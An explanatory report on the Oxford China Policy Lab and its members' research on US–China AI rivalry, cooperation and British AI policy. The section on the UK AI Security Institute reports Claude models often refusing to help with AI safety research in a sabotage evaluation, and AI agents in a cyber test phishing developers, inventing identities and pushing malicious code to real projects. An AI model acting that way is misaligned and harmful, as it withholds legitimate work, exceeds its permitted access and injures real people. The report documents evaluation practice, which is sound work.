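# The Oxford China Policy Lab: research on US–China relations and AI governance

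## What is the Oxford China Policy Lab, who runs it and whom does it train?

The Oxford China Policy Lab (OCPL) is a small group of researchers at Oxford who study how rivalry between the United States and China creates risks for the rest of the world, above all through artificial intelligence. Scott Singer, then a doctoral student there, and Kayla Blomquist, a former American diplomat with an Oxford master's degree, founded it around 2022. Its members publish research and commentary, give evidence to the British Parliament and brief officials privately. They also run a part-time fellowship for people already at Oxford.

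The Oxford China Policy Lab says at the top of its newsletter that its research aims "to mitigate global risks stemming from US-China great power competition". Great power competition is rivalry between the strongest states for military, economic and technological advantage. The phrase became common in Washington again after the first Trump administration featured it prominently in the 2017 National Security Strategy. Singer, one of the lab's founders, described the aim slightly differently on his doctoral student page, *Scott Singer*, where he wrote of "structural risks for third countries". A structural risk arises from the position rivals put each other in, without anyone intending harm. For example, two governments may each rush an untested system into service for fear that the other will do so first. Third countries then live with the results of a contest they did not choose. Singer's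 wording explains the lab's heavy interest in Britain better than the newsletter's does.

AI moved to the centre of the rivalry partly because of chips. Developers train the most capable models on very large numbers of specialised processors. American firms design most of the best ones, one Taiwanese company manufactures nearly all of them, and a single Dutch firm builds the machines that print their finest features. This narrow supply chain gives Washington leverage, and in October 2022 it restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. It has rewritten the rules several times since. The Oxford China Policy Lab's September 2025 newsletter, *How the UK can compete in AI, changing seasons & more*, pointed readers to a RAND study which found that state funds and laboratories were speeding up China's adoption of AI, while the export controls, weak private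 investment and immature domestic hardware still held progress back. Commercial models and chips also have military uses, such as sifting intelligence, picking out targets and finding weaknesses in an enemy's software, so each government has reason to treat the other's commercial progress as a security matter.

The two countries also compete over rules. AI governance means the laws, standards, institutions and agreements that shape how people develop and use AI. A country that exports its approach can make it easier for its companies to do business abroad. Wong and Fedasiuk (2026) argued in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* that the spread of Beijing's regulatory standards would lower barriers for Chinese firms selling AI models and raise costs for American ones. They are concerned with America's market position, a narrower subject than the global risk that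 Singer and Blomquist set out to study.

### Founding and leadership

No founding date is on record. The earliest dated trace of the lab is a grant from the second half of 2022. Its earliest known publication, from about the same time, is written evidence to Parliament on the update of the Integrated Review, the British government's main statement of foreign and defence policy. The University of Oxford's announcement, *Evidence on 'boosting UK-China capabilities' published by UK Foreign Affairs Committee*, is undated, but the House of Commons Foreign Affairs Committee's *Oral evidence* (2022) records a hearing in the same inquiry on 15 November 2022. Singer and Blomquist wrote the submission with Sam Hogg, who ran the newsletter *Beijing to Britain*. The submission dealt with Britain's shortage of Mandarin speakers and China expertise, and AI does not appear in its four main recommendations.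 By December 2023 the lab's emphasis was different. The Future of Life Institute's *Oxford China Policy Lab* (2023), a grant notice from a non-profit concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies, describes a group with "a particular focus on risks stemming from artificial intelligence".

Singer worked on foreign policy before he turned to AI. He earned his first degree at the University of Chicago and studied Mandarin in Taipei. He also worked for the US State Department, the US Senate and a biotechnology start-up, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Scott Singer*. The articles he listed from 2020 to 2022 are about Taiwan, American strategy and the Milk Tea Alliance, an online democracy movement across several Asian countries, and none has AI in its title. For his doctorate, he studied how public opinion would influence the development and regulation of the most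 advanced AI systems. He has since finished it and moved to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, where he is a fellow and co-directs the China AI Initiative. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *Scott Singer*, he was also lead writer of the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which informed SB-53, the first American law governing frontier AI systems, and a writer on the second *International AI Safety Report*, the scientific assessment led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

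Blomquist spent four years as a diplomat in the US Mission to China, where she specialised in the governance of emerging technologies, human rights and the use of new technology in government services. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Kayla Blomquist* also lists non-profit work managing grants for democracy-building and anti-corruption projects in East and Southeast Asia. She studied at the University of Denver and Peking University, then took a master's degree at the Oxford Internet Institute and stayed on for a doctorate. Her research covers the "sociopolitical and bureaucratic drivers" of competition over AI and ways of easing it, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Kayla Blomquist*.

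Hogg began as an outside partner. He grew up between Australia, Scotland and Hong Kong, graduated from Leeds University and worked in the private sector and the British Parliament. He then founded *Beijing to Britain*, a weekly briefing on how British politicians and businesses think about China. He had closed it by June 2024, when The Wire China interviewed him for *Sam Hogg on What to Expect from Britain on China* (2024). By September 2025 he was signing the lab's newsletter as head of policy engagement. Zilan Qian, who holds the same Oxford master's degree as Blomquist, is, or recently was, a programme associate at the lab. In *Bridge or Border*, written for The Wire China, Qian argued against forcing scientists to choose between the United States and China.

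Both founders, Singer and Blomquist, have been called director. In 2022 the university described them as co-directors. Singer's student page calls him "co-founder and director", and the Oxford Internet Institute uses the same words for Blomquist. The two titles probably referred to one shared job, since the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's profile of Singer calls him co-director in one paragraph and director in another. After Singer moved to Carnegie, first as a visiting scholar, his profiles at Just Security and Carnegie described him only as a co-founder of the lab. Most likely, the two ran it together from 2022, Singer gave up the post around the time of his move, and Blomquist has led it since. But the Future of Life Institute also describes Blomquist simply as a co-founder, so a missing title is weak evidence, and it remains unclear who leads the lab in late 2026.

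Singer kept his ties to the lab. Its September 2025 newsletter lists his Carnegie commentary among the work of the lab's experts, and in January 2026 Carnegie published *Soft Power*, evidence to Parliament by Blomquist, Singer and Hogg (2026). They state that the views are their own and do not reflect an official position of the lab, and the newsletter carries a similar disclaimer. The lab can therefore put its name to a person's work without taking a position, and one member's argument does not commit the others.

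### What "at Oxford" means

The lab's tie to the university is looser than its name suggests. In its notice on the 2022 evidence, the University of Oxford described the lab as an interdisciplinary research group working out of the Balliol Interdisciplinary Institute, which belongs to Balliol, the self-governing Oxford college where Singer was a student. A year later, the Future of Life Institute called it a "non-partisan group of researchers" at the university. Neither described it as a university department.

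Smaller details also suggest that the lab is not a formal part of the university. The University of Oxford's listing for *UK-China Relations*, a public seminar in February 2024, gives a Gmail address for the organiser, and the lab's website is outside the university's domain. Its founders were students or recent graduates when they started it, and no professor was among the directors. But the lab holds events in university rooms and advertises them in the university's calendar, and the Oxford Policy Engagement Network, which connects academics with policymakers, paid for the 2022 project. The lab is fairly described as a group of people who study and work at Oxford, based early on at a college institute. It is unclear whether that arrangement with Balliol continues, and none of these descriptions specifies a separate legal form for the lab, such as a company or a charity.

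The lab's closest ties within the university seem to be with the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research programme on AI policy. Singer and Blomquist were both doctoral affiliates there, and fellows of the lab have also worked with it.

### Seminars, newsletter and briefings

OxTalks, the university's calendar of talks, lists two seminars from 2024 on its *Oxford China Policy Lab* page. Hogg spoke on 22 February about relations between Britain and China. On 20 May, Samuel Seitz of Oxford and Nicola Leveringhaus of King's College London discussed China's nuclear strategy in a seminar titled "Where Are the Nukes and Where Are They Going?" The US Defense Department had by then raised its estimate of China's stockpile from the low 200s of warheads in 2020 to more than 500 in 2023. The seminar shows that the lab's interest in great power competition extends beyond AI. Both events took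 place in the Manor Road Building, which houses the politics department.

The newsletter mixes commentary with notices. In the September 2025 issue, Hogg discussed that month's reshuffle of Keir Starmer's government. He thought it too early to tell whether the new ministers would change Britain's approach to China or to AI. The new business secretary, Peter Kyle, had gone to Beijing within a week of his appointment, and American technology companies had pledged billions during President Trump's state visit, but Hogg warned against reading either as a signal, because both had been planned before the reshuffle. The issue also had news of members' publications and panels, and a reading list that included the RAND study, a report on AI in poorer countries, a comparison of Chinese, American and German manufacturing centres, and an essay on countries that try to assemble AI systems without depending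 wholly on the United States or China.

Much less is public about the private briefings. Hogg wrote in the same issue that his colleagues had "met and briefed dozens of diplomats, officials and leaders" in several countries over the previous year, but he did not name the people or countries or say what the briefings covered. That is normal for private briefings, but it means the lab's own count is the only evidence of them. Members also appear at other organisations' events. Blomquist, for example, chaired a Young China Watchers discussion in Hong Kong on whether language models can reshape diplomacy, with speakers from Anthropic, the media company Every and City University of Hong Kong.

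### The fellowship

The lab trains people through the Oxford China Policy Lab Fellowship, a part-time programme on US–China relations, AI and other emerging technologies. *Fellowship, Oxford China Policy Lab* gives the terms for the 2026 cohort. It is an advertisement on a jobs board of the effective altruism movement, which tries to find the ways of doing the most good. Applicants had to be current Oxford graduate students or researchers affiliated with the university, and to apply by 15 November 2025. The programme offered three months of training and mentoring, access to specialists and former fellows, and the chance to publish. A notice on the advertisement says that an AI system wrote the text, so some details may be wrong. No list of that cohort's members is easy to find.

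Ho Ting (Bosco) Hung, a master's student in international relations who was a fellow in an earlier cohort, lists a fellowship of about eight months rather than three on his CV, from December 2024 to July 2025 (Hung, 2026). The lab may have shortened the programme since then, or Hung may have counted the time he needed to finish his research after the formal part ended.

His case also shows most clearly what a fellow does. The programme gave him a £1,000 research grant. He worked on debates about AI safety and on China's efforts to build AI capacity, and he attended round tables on Chinese AI governance at Chatham House, the London foreign policy institute. In April 2025 he published an essay on AI safety in Tech Policy Press, an online magazine, whose page *Ho Ting (Bosco) Hung* describes him first as a fellow of the lab. That September, after the fellowship had ended, he and Moritz von Knebel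 published an article in The Diplomat on why China exports AI infrastructure instead of semiconductors.

Hung then went further into AI policy. From October 2025 to January 2026 he was one of about 50 Young Thinkers, chosen from more than 1,400 applicants, at the Centre for European Policy Studies in Brussels. In November 2025 he joined a research programme at the Cambridge AI Safety Hub, where he analysed data on AI governance with a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and in February 2026 he began mentoring junior researchers at Impact First in London. It is hard to judge how much the lab contributed to this, because Hung had held an AI policy fellowship with a student group at Berkeley before he joined, and during his time at the lab he also worked on AI safety under Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative.

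Shannon Hong began her career in industry as a product manager at Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers. She later did research on the democratic governance of AI with the Open Future Foundation and Creative Commons. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Shannon Hong* lists her as a research fellow at the lab and an affiliate of the Initiative while she studied for an MBA at Oxford's business school. It doesn't cover her career after the MBA.

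## What do its researchers say about China and artificial intelligence?

The lab's work starts from the premise that rivalry between the United States and China is dangerous whichever country is ahead. Its members have argued this mostly in other institutions' publications, and no report on Chinese AI policy under the lab's own name is easy to find. The fullest statement of the argument is *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel et al., 2025). Its two lead authors, Kayla Blomquist and Elisabeth Siegel, and one of the 14 other authors, Scott Singer, listed the lab as an affiliation. But the lab is not one of the paper's three named partner organisations, so the paper is best described as work that the lab's members led for other institutions. The partners are the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, the Carnegie Endowment and Concordia AI, a social enterprise in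 Beijing and Singapore that works on AI safety.

### How rivalry could raise the risk

The argument begins with each government's fear that the other will gain a military or economic lead it cannot close. Careful testing takes time and money that could go into making systems more capable, so a government afraid of falling behind has a reason to cut testing short and deploy sooner. Blomquist and colleagues describe this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both cooperated. The United States can gain a lead by hurrying if China is careful, and has to hurry to avoid losing ground if China hurries too. China faces the same choice, and both end up with less safety than either wanted.

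Rivalry also discourages countries from sharing safety research. Many techniques that make a system safer also make it more useful, so a government may prefer to keep them secret. Researchers in each country then have to find for themselves flaws that the other side already knows about. As a result, governments are likely to have more systems with undiscovered faults and to know little about each other's technology. When a system fails, the other side may mistake the accident for an attack. Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), on the American think tank's long-running unofficial dialogue with Tsinghua University, reports that both governments recognise this danger of unintended escalation.

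Distrust has already spread to ordinary products. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre at the same university, notes that Washington restricted imports of advanced Chinese humanoid robots and internet-connected power inverters. China's national vulnerability database reported an alleged backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and Alibaba barred its staff from using the model. The centre warns of a cycle of escalation. These cases show growing suspicion on both sides, but they don't show that either has tested its own systems less as a result.

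Blomquist and colleagues reason from the theory of public goods and from the history of climate, nuclear and health policy. The main gap in their argument is that they give no example of a government that released an AI system early because of its rival. They also describe a cause of weak safety unrelated to China. A company pays the full cost of its safety work but shares the benefits with everyone, so it tends to do too little. American developers would therefore have reason to rush even if China had no AI industry. Rivalry between states probably makes this worse, but nobody has measured by how much.

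### Can the two countries cooperate?

Many people in Washington accept that the race is dangerous but still oppose talks, because they do not expect China to keep a bargain. According to a contributor to ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?*, these critics argue that Beijing has a long record of dissembling in arms control and military communication, and that it will use AI talks as cover for complaints about export controls. The contributor concedes that they may be right. The only round of official talks before 2026, held in Geneva in 2024, partly supports their view. According to Singer's *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026), the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese sent foreign policy specialists who wanted the export controls lifted.

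Cooperation could help even an honest rival, a problem Blomquist and colleagues call the "safety-capability paradox". Better ways of working out what happens inside a model (interpretability) would help people supervise AI systems and might also help them build more powerful ones. The same applies to research on alignment (getting a system to pursue the goals its developers intend) and on reliability.

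Blomquist and colleagues reply that some safety measures are worth taking whatever the other side does. If a measure spares a country more harm than it costs, the country gains by adopting it even if its rival does nothing, so there is no prisoner's dilemma. They apply to great powers and AI safety the economist Mancur Olson's idea of a "privileged group", in which at least one member has enough to gain from a public good to supply it alone. For example, the United States has good reason to check whether an American model could help a terrorist make a pathogen, even if China checks nothing. If it then shares the testing method and China uses it, Americans are safer still, because a pathogen made with a Chinese model could reach them too. If China ignores the method, the United States has lost very little.

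This works only for measures that do not make a rival's systems much more capable. Blomquist and colleagues say these include testing protocols, tools for detecting harmful content, incident response plans and shutdown mechanisms. They also warn that great powers acting separately may still provoke each other into racing.

Singer reached a similar position in a commentary Carnegie published the day before President Trump met Xi Jinping in Beijing in May 2026. He rejected any deal that trades chips for safety promises, and thought a grand bargain was neither realistic nor desirable. Instead, he wanted narrow talks about how to test models for extreme risks, including how to organise red teams, which try to make a model misbehave so that its developers can fix the weakness. He wanted both sides to withhold the prompts they use to extract sensitive data from models, as well as specialised knowledge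 in fields such as biology. His main evidence that such talks had become possible was the Shanghai AI Lab's own tests for extreme risks, whose results Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark called similar to his company's. In an earlier paper for Carnegie, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) studied China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes that other governments have set up.

The two governments agreed to restart talks after the summit, though they described the subject differently. AI Safety in China, Concordia AI's newsletter, reports that the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, wanted to stop powerful models from reaching non-state actors. Before the summit, the Chinese ambassador had spoken more broadly of a "race to the top" on safety, and the official Chinese announcement gave no details. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI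 risks*, recommended much the same limits as Singer, with a modest exchange of technical practices, no formal negotiation and no discussion of export controls. They proposed that both delegations combine senior officials with technical experts, to avoid a repeat of Geneva.

How urgent the talks are depends partly on how far behind China is. In May, Singer expected Chinese models to soon match Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 at finding security flaws that experts had missed. Sebastian Raschka, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), calculated from benchmark scores that the best Chinese model with downloadable weights, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in October 2026 that open-weight models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. By either estimate, Chinese models should by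 now be close to the level that worried Bessent in the spring. Developers cannot take back a model once people have downloaded it. The gap to the strongest American systems is wider because the leading companies have unreleased models.

The case for narrow cooperation is therefore fairly strong, but it covers only the easier part of the problem, such as sharing testing methods, which doesn't require trust. A country can't safely delay a military system or hold back a more capable model unless it has some way to check that its rival is doing the same, and the fear of falling behind affects these decisions most.

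### Will the AI+ plan work?

In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, set out its AI+ strategy to spread AI through six areas of national life, from scientific research to public administration. Singer (2025), in *China Wants to Integrate AI Into 90 Percent of Its Economy*, predicted that the plan would not succeed by 2030. He wrote the commentary for Carnegie, not for the lab.

At a panel in Davos in January 2026, Professor Gong Ke described the 90% target as a penetration rate for AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. The target is therefore not a share of the economy. According to Digital Watch's *China's AI+ Economy* (2026), he gave the goals as 70% by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. A penetration rate measures how widely people use something and is a poor guide to how much they gain from it. A factory that uses an agent to answer email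 might count the same as one that has reorganised production around AI. Geopolitechs' *A Davos Discussion on China's "AI+" Policy*, about the same panel, likewise describes the targets as aiming to make AI a widely available basic capability.

Singer's argument rests on a comparison with Internet+, the mid-2010s campaign to bring traditional industries online. The central government signalled what it wanted, and local governments and private investors supplied the money. Many projects failed, but enough succeeded to transform the digital economy. China was then gaining an average of 238 new venture capital funds a year, and its share of the world's equity funding for AI start-ups rose from 11% in 2016 to 48% in 2017.

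Venture funding for Chinese AI start-ups fell by nearly half year on year in early 2025, and in the second quarter it was only $4.7 billion, the lowest in a decade. Singer blamed slow growth, uncertain regulation, geopolitical tension and the Communist Party's willingness to put ideological control ahead of innovation. Local governments were too deep in debt to make up the whole shortfall.

Singer also thought AI needed patient investors more than the internet had. Mobile payments and food delivery already worked when China adopted them, so companies needed money mainly to find customers and build logistics. A hospital has to fit AI to its medical procedures, its existing software and the law, which can take years. Without investors willing to wait, most projects would stall before they became useful. Singer concluded that American policymakers should not weaken safeguards on advanced AI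 out of fear of the plan. Exaggerated reports of the other side's progress make rivalry more dangerous if the danger comes from each side's fear of losing.

Figures for 2026 that measure adoption on the plan's own terms are hard to find, so the forecast can only be tested indirectly. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, written after Shanghai's annual AI conference, reports that Chinese developers earn little at home from text models and general assistants, that video generation is the exception, and that growth increasingly comes from customers abroad. The low domestic earnings fit Singer's prediction, although people may use AI a lot and pay little for it, especially when good models are free to download. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* also questions whether China has any real advantage in spreading AI. It adds that Chinese industrial policy lowers the value of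 companies, but that their access to American capital markets partly offsets this.

Other conditions have improved since Singer wrote. He put youth unemployment at over 17%, but it was 15.6% in May 2026, according to BISI's *Evaluating China's AI ambitions under the 15th Five Year Plan*. He also counted export controls among the burdens on Chinese technology. The Trump administration has since reversed course on AI chips in the hope of stable relations with Beijing, according to Bresnick's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* (2026). Asia Society's report finds that the controls still impose measurable costs but Chinese companies have learned to adapt to them.

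The weakest part of Singer's case is its reliance on venture capital. Start-ups need it, but a company like Alibaba can pay for AI out of its own revenue, and the RAND study found that state funds and laboratories help too. Singer also predicted that China would fall short of a "whole-of-society economic transformation". He could be right even if China meets its target of putting an AI agent in nine workplaces out of ten, because productivity might barely change.

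Singer later took a less one-sided view in *How China's AI diffusion plan could backfire*, an opinion piece for the publication Transformer. He repeated his worry about capital and added that the plan could also fail because of wasteful competition between local governments or unexpected technical obstacles. But he thought China would find it harder to cope if the plan succeeded too quickly than if it failed. Students might graduate into professions that AI had transformed since they enrolled, and unemployment among graduates of good universities would threaten social stability. He noted that the plan calls for assessments of the risk to employment, and that experts convened by TC260, a Chinese standards body, were studying job losses, emotional dependence on AI companions and the misuse of open models by terrorists.

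There is some evidence that the authorities share this concern. BISI reports that a Chinese court ruled in 2025 that adopting AI is not in itself a valid reason to dismiss workers, and that Beijing's labour bureau published the decision as a model case. Singer's revised view is more plausible than his original headline but harder to prove wrong, because he now treats both slow and fast adoption as problems. He allows for a good outcome, in which AI creates new professional jobs and the government reforms education in time.

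### Are the two countries in the same race?

In *It's Not Just Technology*, a January 2024 article for the American online law and security journal *Just Security*, Blomquist questioned part of the usual picture of an AI race, in which the United States and China want the same thing. She pointed out that other countries also hope to become an "AI superpower". People often describe the European Union as a regulatory superpower, and Britain had recently joined the competition. Her distinction between technological and regulatory leadership matters to the argument about risk, because a government that can lead in one way has less reason to panic about losing in another. It may not reassure Washington or Beijing, though, since neither is likely to accept influence over rules as a substitute for military strength.

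Since 2023, Chinese companies have had to file every AI model meant for the public with regulators before launch. For *China's AI Landscape*, Zilan Qian, the lab's programme associate, studied more than 6,000 of these records, up to November 2025, to see what the companies build. She concluded that the industry is a free-for-all without a central plan, contrary to the common story of a state-backed sprint towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most mental tasks. Gong similarly said that the AI+ plan puts adoption ahead of AGI.

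The filings are better evidence than official speeches, because they record products that companies meant to launch. But they cover only services for the public, so they leave out military systems and unreleased research models. A count of filings also gives a small customer-service tool the same weight as a leading general model. Thousands of companies could be making modest products while a handful pursue AGI. The short gap that Raschka measured suggests that at least one Chinese developer is working close to the frontier. Qian's evidence counts against the idea that Beijing directs the whole industry towards one goal, but it can't show whether a few companies are racing towards AGI.

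### AI safety debates and China's influence abroad

Hung, the former fellow, has written about how governments discuss AI safety and how China builds influence through AI. In *Breaking Down AI Safety*, an essay for Tech Policy Press, Hung (2025) argued that international talks had stalled because the term "AI safety" is too broad, covering everything from biased algorithms to human extinction. People at large summits have different risks in mind and so agree on little. He proposed keeping the summits but adding specialised working groups and smaller conferences, where agreement would be easier.

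Hung's essay is not about China, but his advice resembles Singer's call for narrow talks. Geneva illustrates the problem he described, though he did not mention it. His evidence is thin because he did not compare broad meetings with specialised ones. More meetings could also divide the debate further, and small countries and charities may not have the staff to attend them all. He also argued that AI is a tool and becomes a threat only through how people use it, which is hard to reconcile with his remark that loss of control deserves serious attention.

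His work on China's influence abroad is harder to assess. Besides the article in The Diplomat on exports of AI infrastructure, he and Moritz von Knebel have written a paper, *Dual Pathways to Power*, which Hung listed in early 2026 as under review at a journal. According to its subtitle, China replicates a "playbook of parallel building and institutional capture" in AI governance, meaning that it sets up new international bodies while gaining influence over existing ones. Neither work came out under the lab's name.

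Other research supports the general picture. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes how Beijing works inside the United Nations and through informal groups around it. In 2024 the General Assembly adopted by consensus a Chinese-sponsored resolution that linked AI to sustainable development and national sovereignty. An article in War on the Rocks, an American magazine on defence and strategy, lists three Chinese initiatives on global AI governance between 2023 and 2025, including an action plan to help poorer countries develop and use AI. China is also selling hardware. Weber and Laha (2026), in *Marginalizing Europe*, found that it exports AI technology above all to Southeast Asia, from where Chinese manufacturers send goods to other regions.

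Whether this amounts to "capture" is debatable. Every member state accepted the resolution, which may show that China offered poorer countries something they wanted. The Carnegie Endowment compares China with the United States, which shaped the rules of the internet to reflect democratic values and benefit Western companies.

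## What does the lab recommend that Britain do about AI?

Members of the lab think Britain, like China, can gain influence by shaping how other countries govern AI. Kayla Blomquist and Sam Hogg advise Britain to specialise in checking whether AI systems are safe and secure, rather than compete with the United States and China over computing power. They want Britain to export that expertise and use the standing it gains to mediate between the two countries.

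Blomquist and Hogg (2025) make the argument most briefly in *How can Britain compete in artificial intelligence?*, a letter to The Economist replying to an article about the British supercomputer Isambard-AI. They conceded that Britain could not match China's "deep AI ecosystem" or the $320bn they said America was spending that year. But they thought that the industry was neglecting safety, and that safety and governance would become more pressing as AI grew more powerful. Britain had a head start because it had hosted the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in 2023, and had set up a state body to test AI models.

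The same month, the lab announced in its newsletter that Parliament had published evidence from Blomquist and Hogg to the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee. According to the lab, they argued that Britain's approach to AI gives it "significant soft power influence and leverage in the scientific realm". The submission is hard to find, but it probably went to the committee's *Science diplomacy* inquiry into how Britain could use research to gain influence abroad, which accepted written evidence until 7 April 2025.

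A longer version of the argument, which is easier to find, is in the evidence that Blomquist, Singer and Hogg finished on 3 March 2025 for a separate Foreign Affairs Committee inquiry into soft power. The newsletter's remark that Parliament had "again" published the lab's analysis probably refers to the 2022 evidence on China expertise, not to this document, which seems to have come out only in January 2026. Dolea (2026), in *Written evidence submitted to the Foreign Affairs Committee's call for evidence*, gives that month for another submission to the same inquiry. According to the University of Oxford, the 2022 evidence also called for fuller use of existing rules on exports and investment, and for a "China House" to coordinate policy across departments.

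Blomquist and colleagues follow the political scientist Joseph Nye in defining soft power as getting what you want by attracting other countries rather than forcing or paying them. They argue that Britain has unusual expertise in testing and governing advanced AI, which other governments and companies want. By sharing it, they say, Britain would earn their trust, hear early about new technology, help decide what international talks cover, and stay on good terms with both the United States and China. Britain could have the expertise without gaining the influence, so each of these claims needs its own evidence.

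### Does Britain have rare expertise?

The best evidence that it does is the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for serious risks, sometimes before they are released. In *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy*, Cavanaugh and Singer (2026) wrote that AISI was the only body outside the United States to get early access to Anthropic's Mythos models. The aim was to find weaknesses before the models reached critical infrastructure.

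The institute also designs new kinds of test. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research if an AI company used them as coding assistants. They found no confirmed sabotage, but two Claude models often refused to help with safety work. One of the two was an unreleased early version of Opus 4.5, a kind of model that few outsiders get to examine.

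The institute's reputation suffered in the summer of 2026. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems during a cybersecurity test. The team found that AI agents had taken sustained action against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). The activity had begun on 25 July. In 122 attempts at two test challenges, the institute counted 19 cases of unsanctioned action on the live internet, according to the technical paper quoted by the software developer Willison (2026) in *Incident Report*. The Record reported that an agent built on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 invented online identities, sent phishing emails to developers and tried to get malicious code into a real software project. The developer refused the code, and the institute knows of no resulting harm.

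The institute had given the agents internet access and switched off safety filters to see what they could do. It had not told them to stay off the internet, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). Afterwards it began to build real-time monitoring and finer network controls into its tests, and it searched about 40,000 old transcripts for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. One would expect a leading tester to have taken these precautions already.

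Other testers had made comparable mistakes. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) recounts three incidents in which Claude models got into real computer systems because an outside evaluator's test environment was misconfigured. But a country that wants to export its judgement about safe testing has to do better than other testers.

The institute was at least open about the episode. It published a technical report within about a week of noticing the activity and admitted it was not yet sure when the agent had understood that its actions were real, as Axios reported. The incident hurts Britain's claim to test models safely more than its claim to rare expertise, which still rests on the institute's research and its early access to models. American companies grant that access and could withdraw it.

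It is less clear how far the expertise extends beyond the institute. Cavanaugh and Singer count more than 12,500 people in Britain's AI assurance industry, which checks AI systems for customers. They write that the industry grew up around the institute but give no evidence for this. Much assurance work probably has little to do with frontier models. Checking a bank's loan software for bias, for instance, takes different skills from testing whether a model can carry out a cyberattack.

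### Do other countries want it?

Blomquist and colleagues mainly cite examples of others imitating Britain. After Britain set up its institute, the United States, Japan, South Korea, Canada and others created similar bodies, and Seoul and Paris hosted further summits. Britain also brought together AI companies from several countries to promise safety frameworks, which set out how a company will handle extreme risks. The submission credits these efforts with inspiring similar promises by companies in China. Cavanaugh and Singer add the example of the *International AI Safety Report*, to which Singer contributed. Britain convened more than 100 experts to write it, with advisers nominated by over 30 governments.

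Other governments evidently thought the British model worth copying, but they may not buy British services or follow British advice, and a country with its own institute may need Britain less. Blomquist and colleagues propose measuring soft power by counting imitators, company commitments, academic citations and research partnerships. None of these would show whether a British firm had won a contract abroad or a foreign government had changed a decision.

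The submission uses "export" for two activities. British firms can sell audits and evaluations, which earns money, and the government can share what it has learned, which may earn goodwill. The submission recommends both but doesn't estimate the demand for either.

Its most promising suggestion is that Britain develop simple evaluation and safety tools for poorer countries with modest technical resources, which are unlikely to build an institute like AISI soon. China is courting many of the same governments, so Britain would offer them an alternative. Blomquist and colleagues also want the Foreign Office to train some diplomats as AI specialists, though they admit this would be expensive and compete with other priorities.

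### Can Britain mediate between Washington and Beijing?

The main precedent is Bletchley, where the United States and China both signed a British-led declaration on AI safety at a time of high tension. Blomquist and colleagues note that Chinese leaders still often praise it. An October 2024 Carnegie Endowment commentary had already described Britain as a bridge between the two countries and said that inviting China was right, though politically difficult.

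But a host needs much less trust than a mediator. At Bletchley, the two governments only had to agree on general language, and neither gave up anything it valued. They have since dealt with each other directly, at Geneva in 2024 and in the talks they agreed to restart after the Beijing summit of May 2026. There is no sign that either asked Britain to help.

Britain also depends heavily on American technology. American firms pledged billions during President Trump's 2025 state visit, and the two countries' AI institutes agreed to work together further. Such deals give Britain a reason to avoid offending Washington, and they give Beijing a reason to doubt that Britain is neutral.

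The dependence became obvious in 2026, when the American government put export controls on Anthropic's latest models. The controls effectively barred foreigners from using them, according to Computer Weekly's *US Anthropic restrictions dent UK tech sovereignty ambition*, while OpenAI's latest models went only to a small group of approved American organisations. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, told the Commons that this proved there was a "kill switch". Britain's reputation for safety work had not protected its ordinary users. The institute was testing Mythos 5 within weeks of her statement, which suggests that the controls shut it out only briefly, if at all. Its expertise may secure access for its own staff but not for British companies and universities.

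Other Oxford researchers have drawn a different lesson from this dependence, that Britain should pool money, talent and infrastructure with other middle powers. They urged this at a briefing described in the Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* (2026). They suggested Canada, France, Japan and South Korea as partners, and the physics laboratory CERN and the aircraft maker Airbus as models. Britain would then help build advanced AI as well as test it.

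Relations with China are also difficult. David Lammy, then foreign secretary, told the Commons in June 2025 that not engaging with China was "no choice at all", according to the debate record on Parallel Parliament (2025). But Britain had banned Huawei from its 5G networks in 2020, after American sanctions on the company, and Parliament remains concerned about Chinese technology. In May 2026 four experts told the Business and Trade Committee that dependence on Chinese supplies limits British policy, according to Beyond the Vote's *Committee oral evidence · 19 May 2026 · HC 124* (2026). Beyond the Vote also summarised a session of the same inquiry at which a former chief executive of the chip designer Imagination Technologies described an attempted takeover by a Chinese state-owned enterprise and failures in Britain's screening of foreign investment.

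Britain can still talk to Beijing about AI. Participants in an Aspen Digital round table, some of them from government and defence, suggested that Britain look for "common cause" with China on AI safety. They also thought that Britain could not outcompete China in emerging technologies and should be realistic about it.

Blomquist and colleagues propose that Britain act as a mediator, but in the same submission they recommend that it counter Chinese influence by offering Asian democracies an alternative to Chinese models of AI governance and publicising uses of AI that violate international norms. Britain could do both, but the more it campaigns against China's approach, the less likely Beijing is to accept it as a mediator. They do not discuss this problem among the obstacles they list, which include rising technological nationalism.

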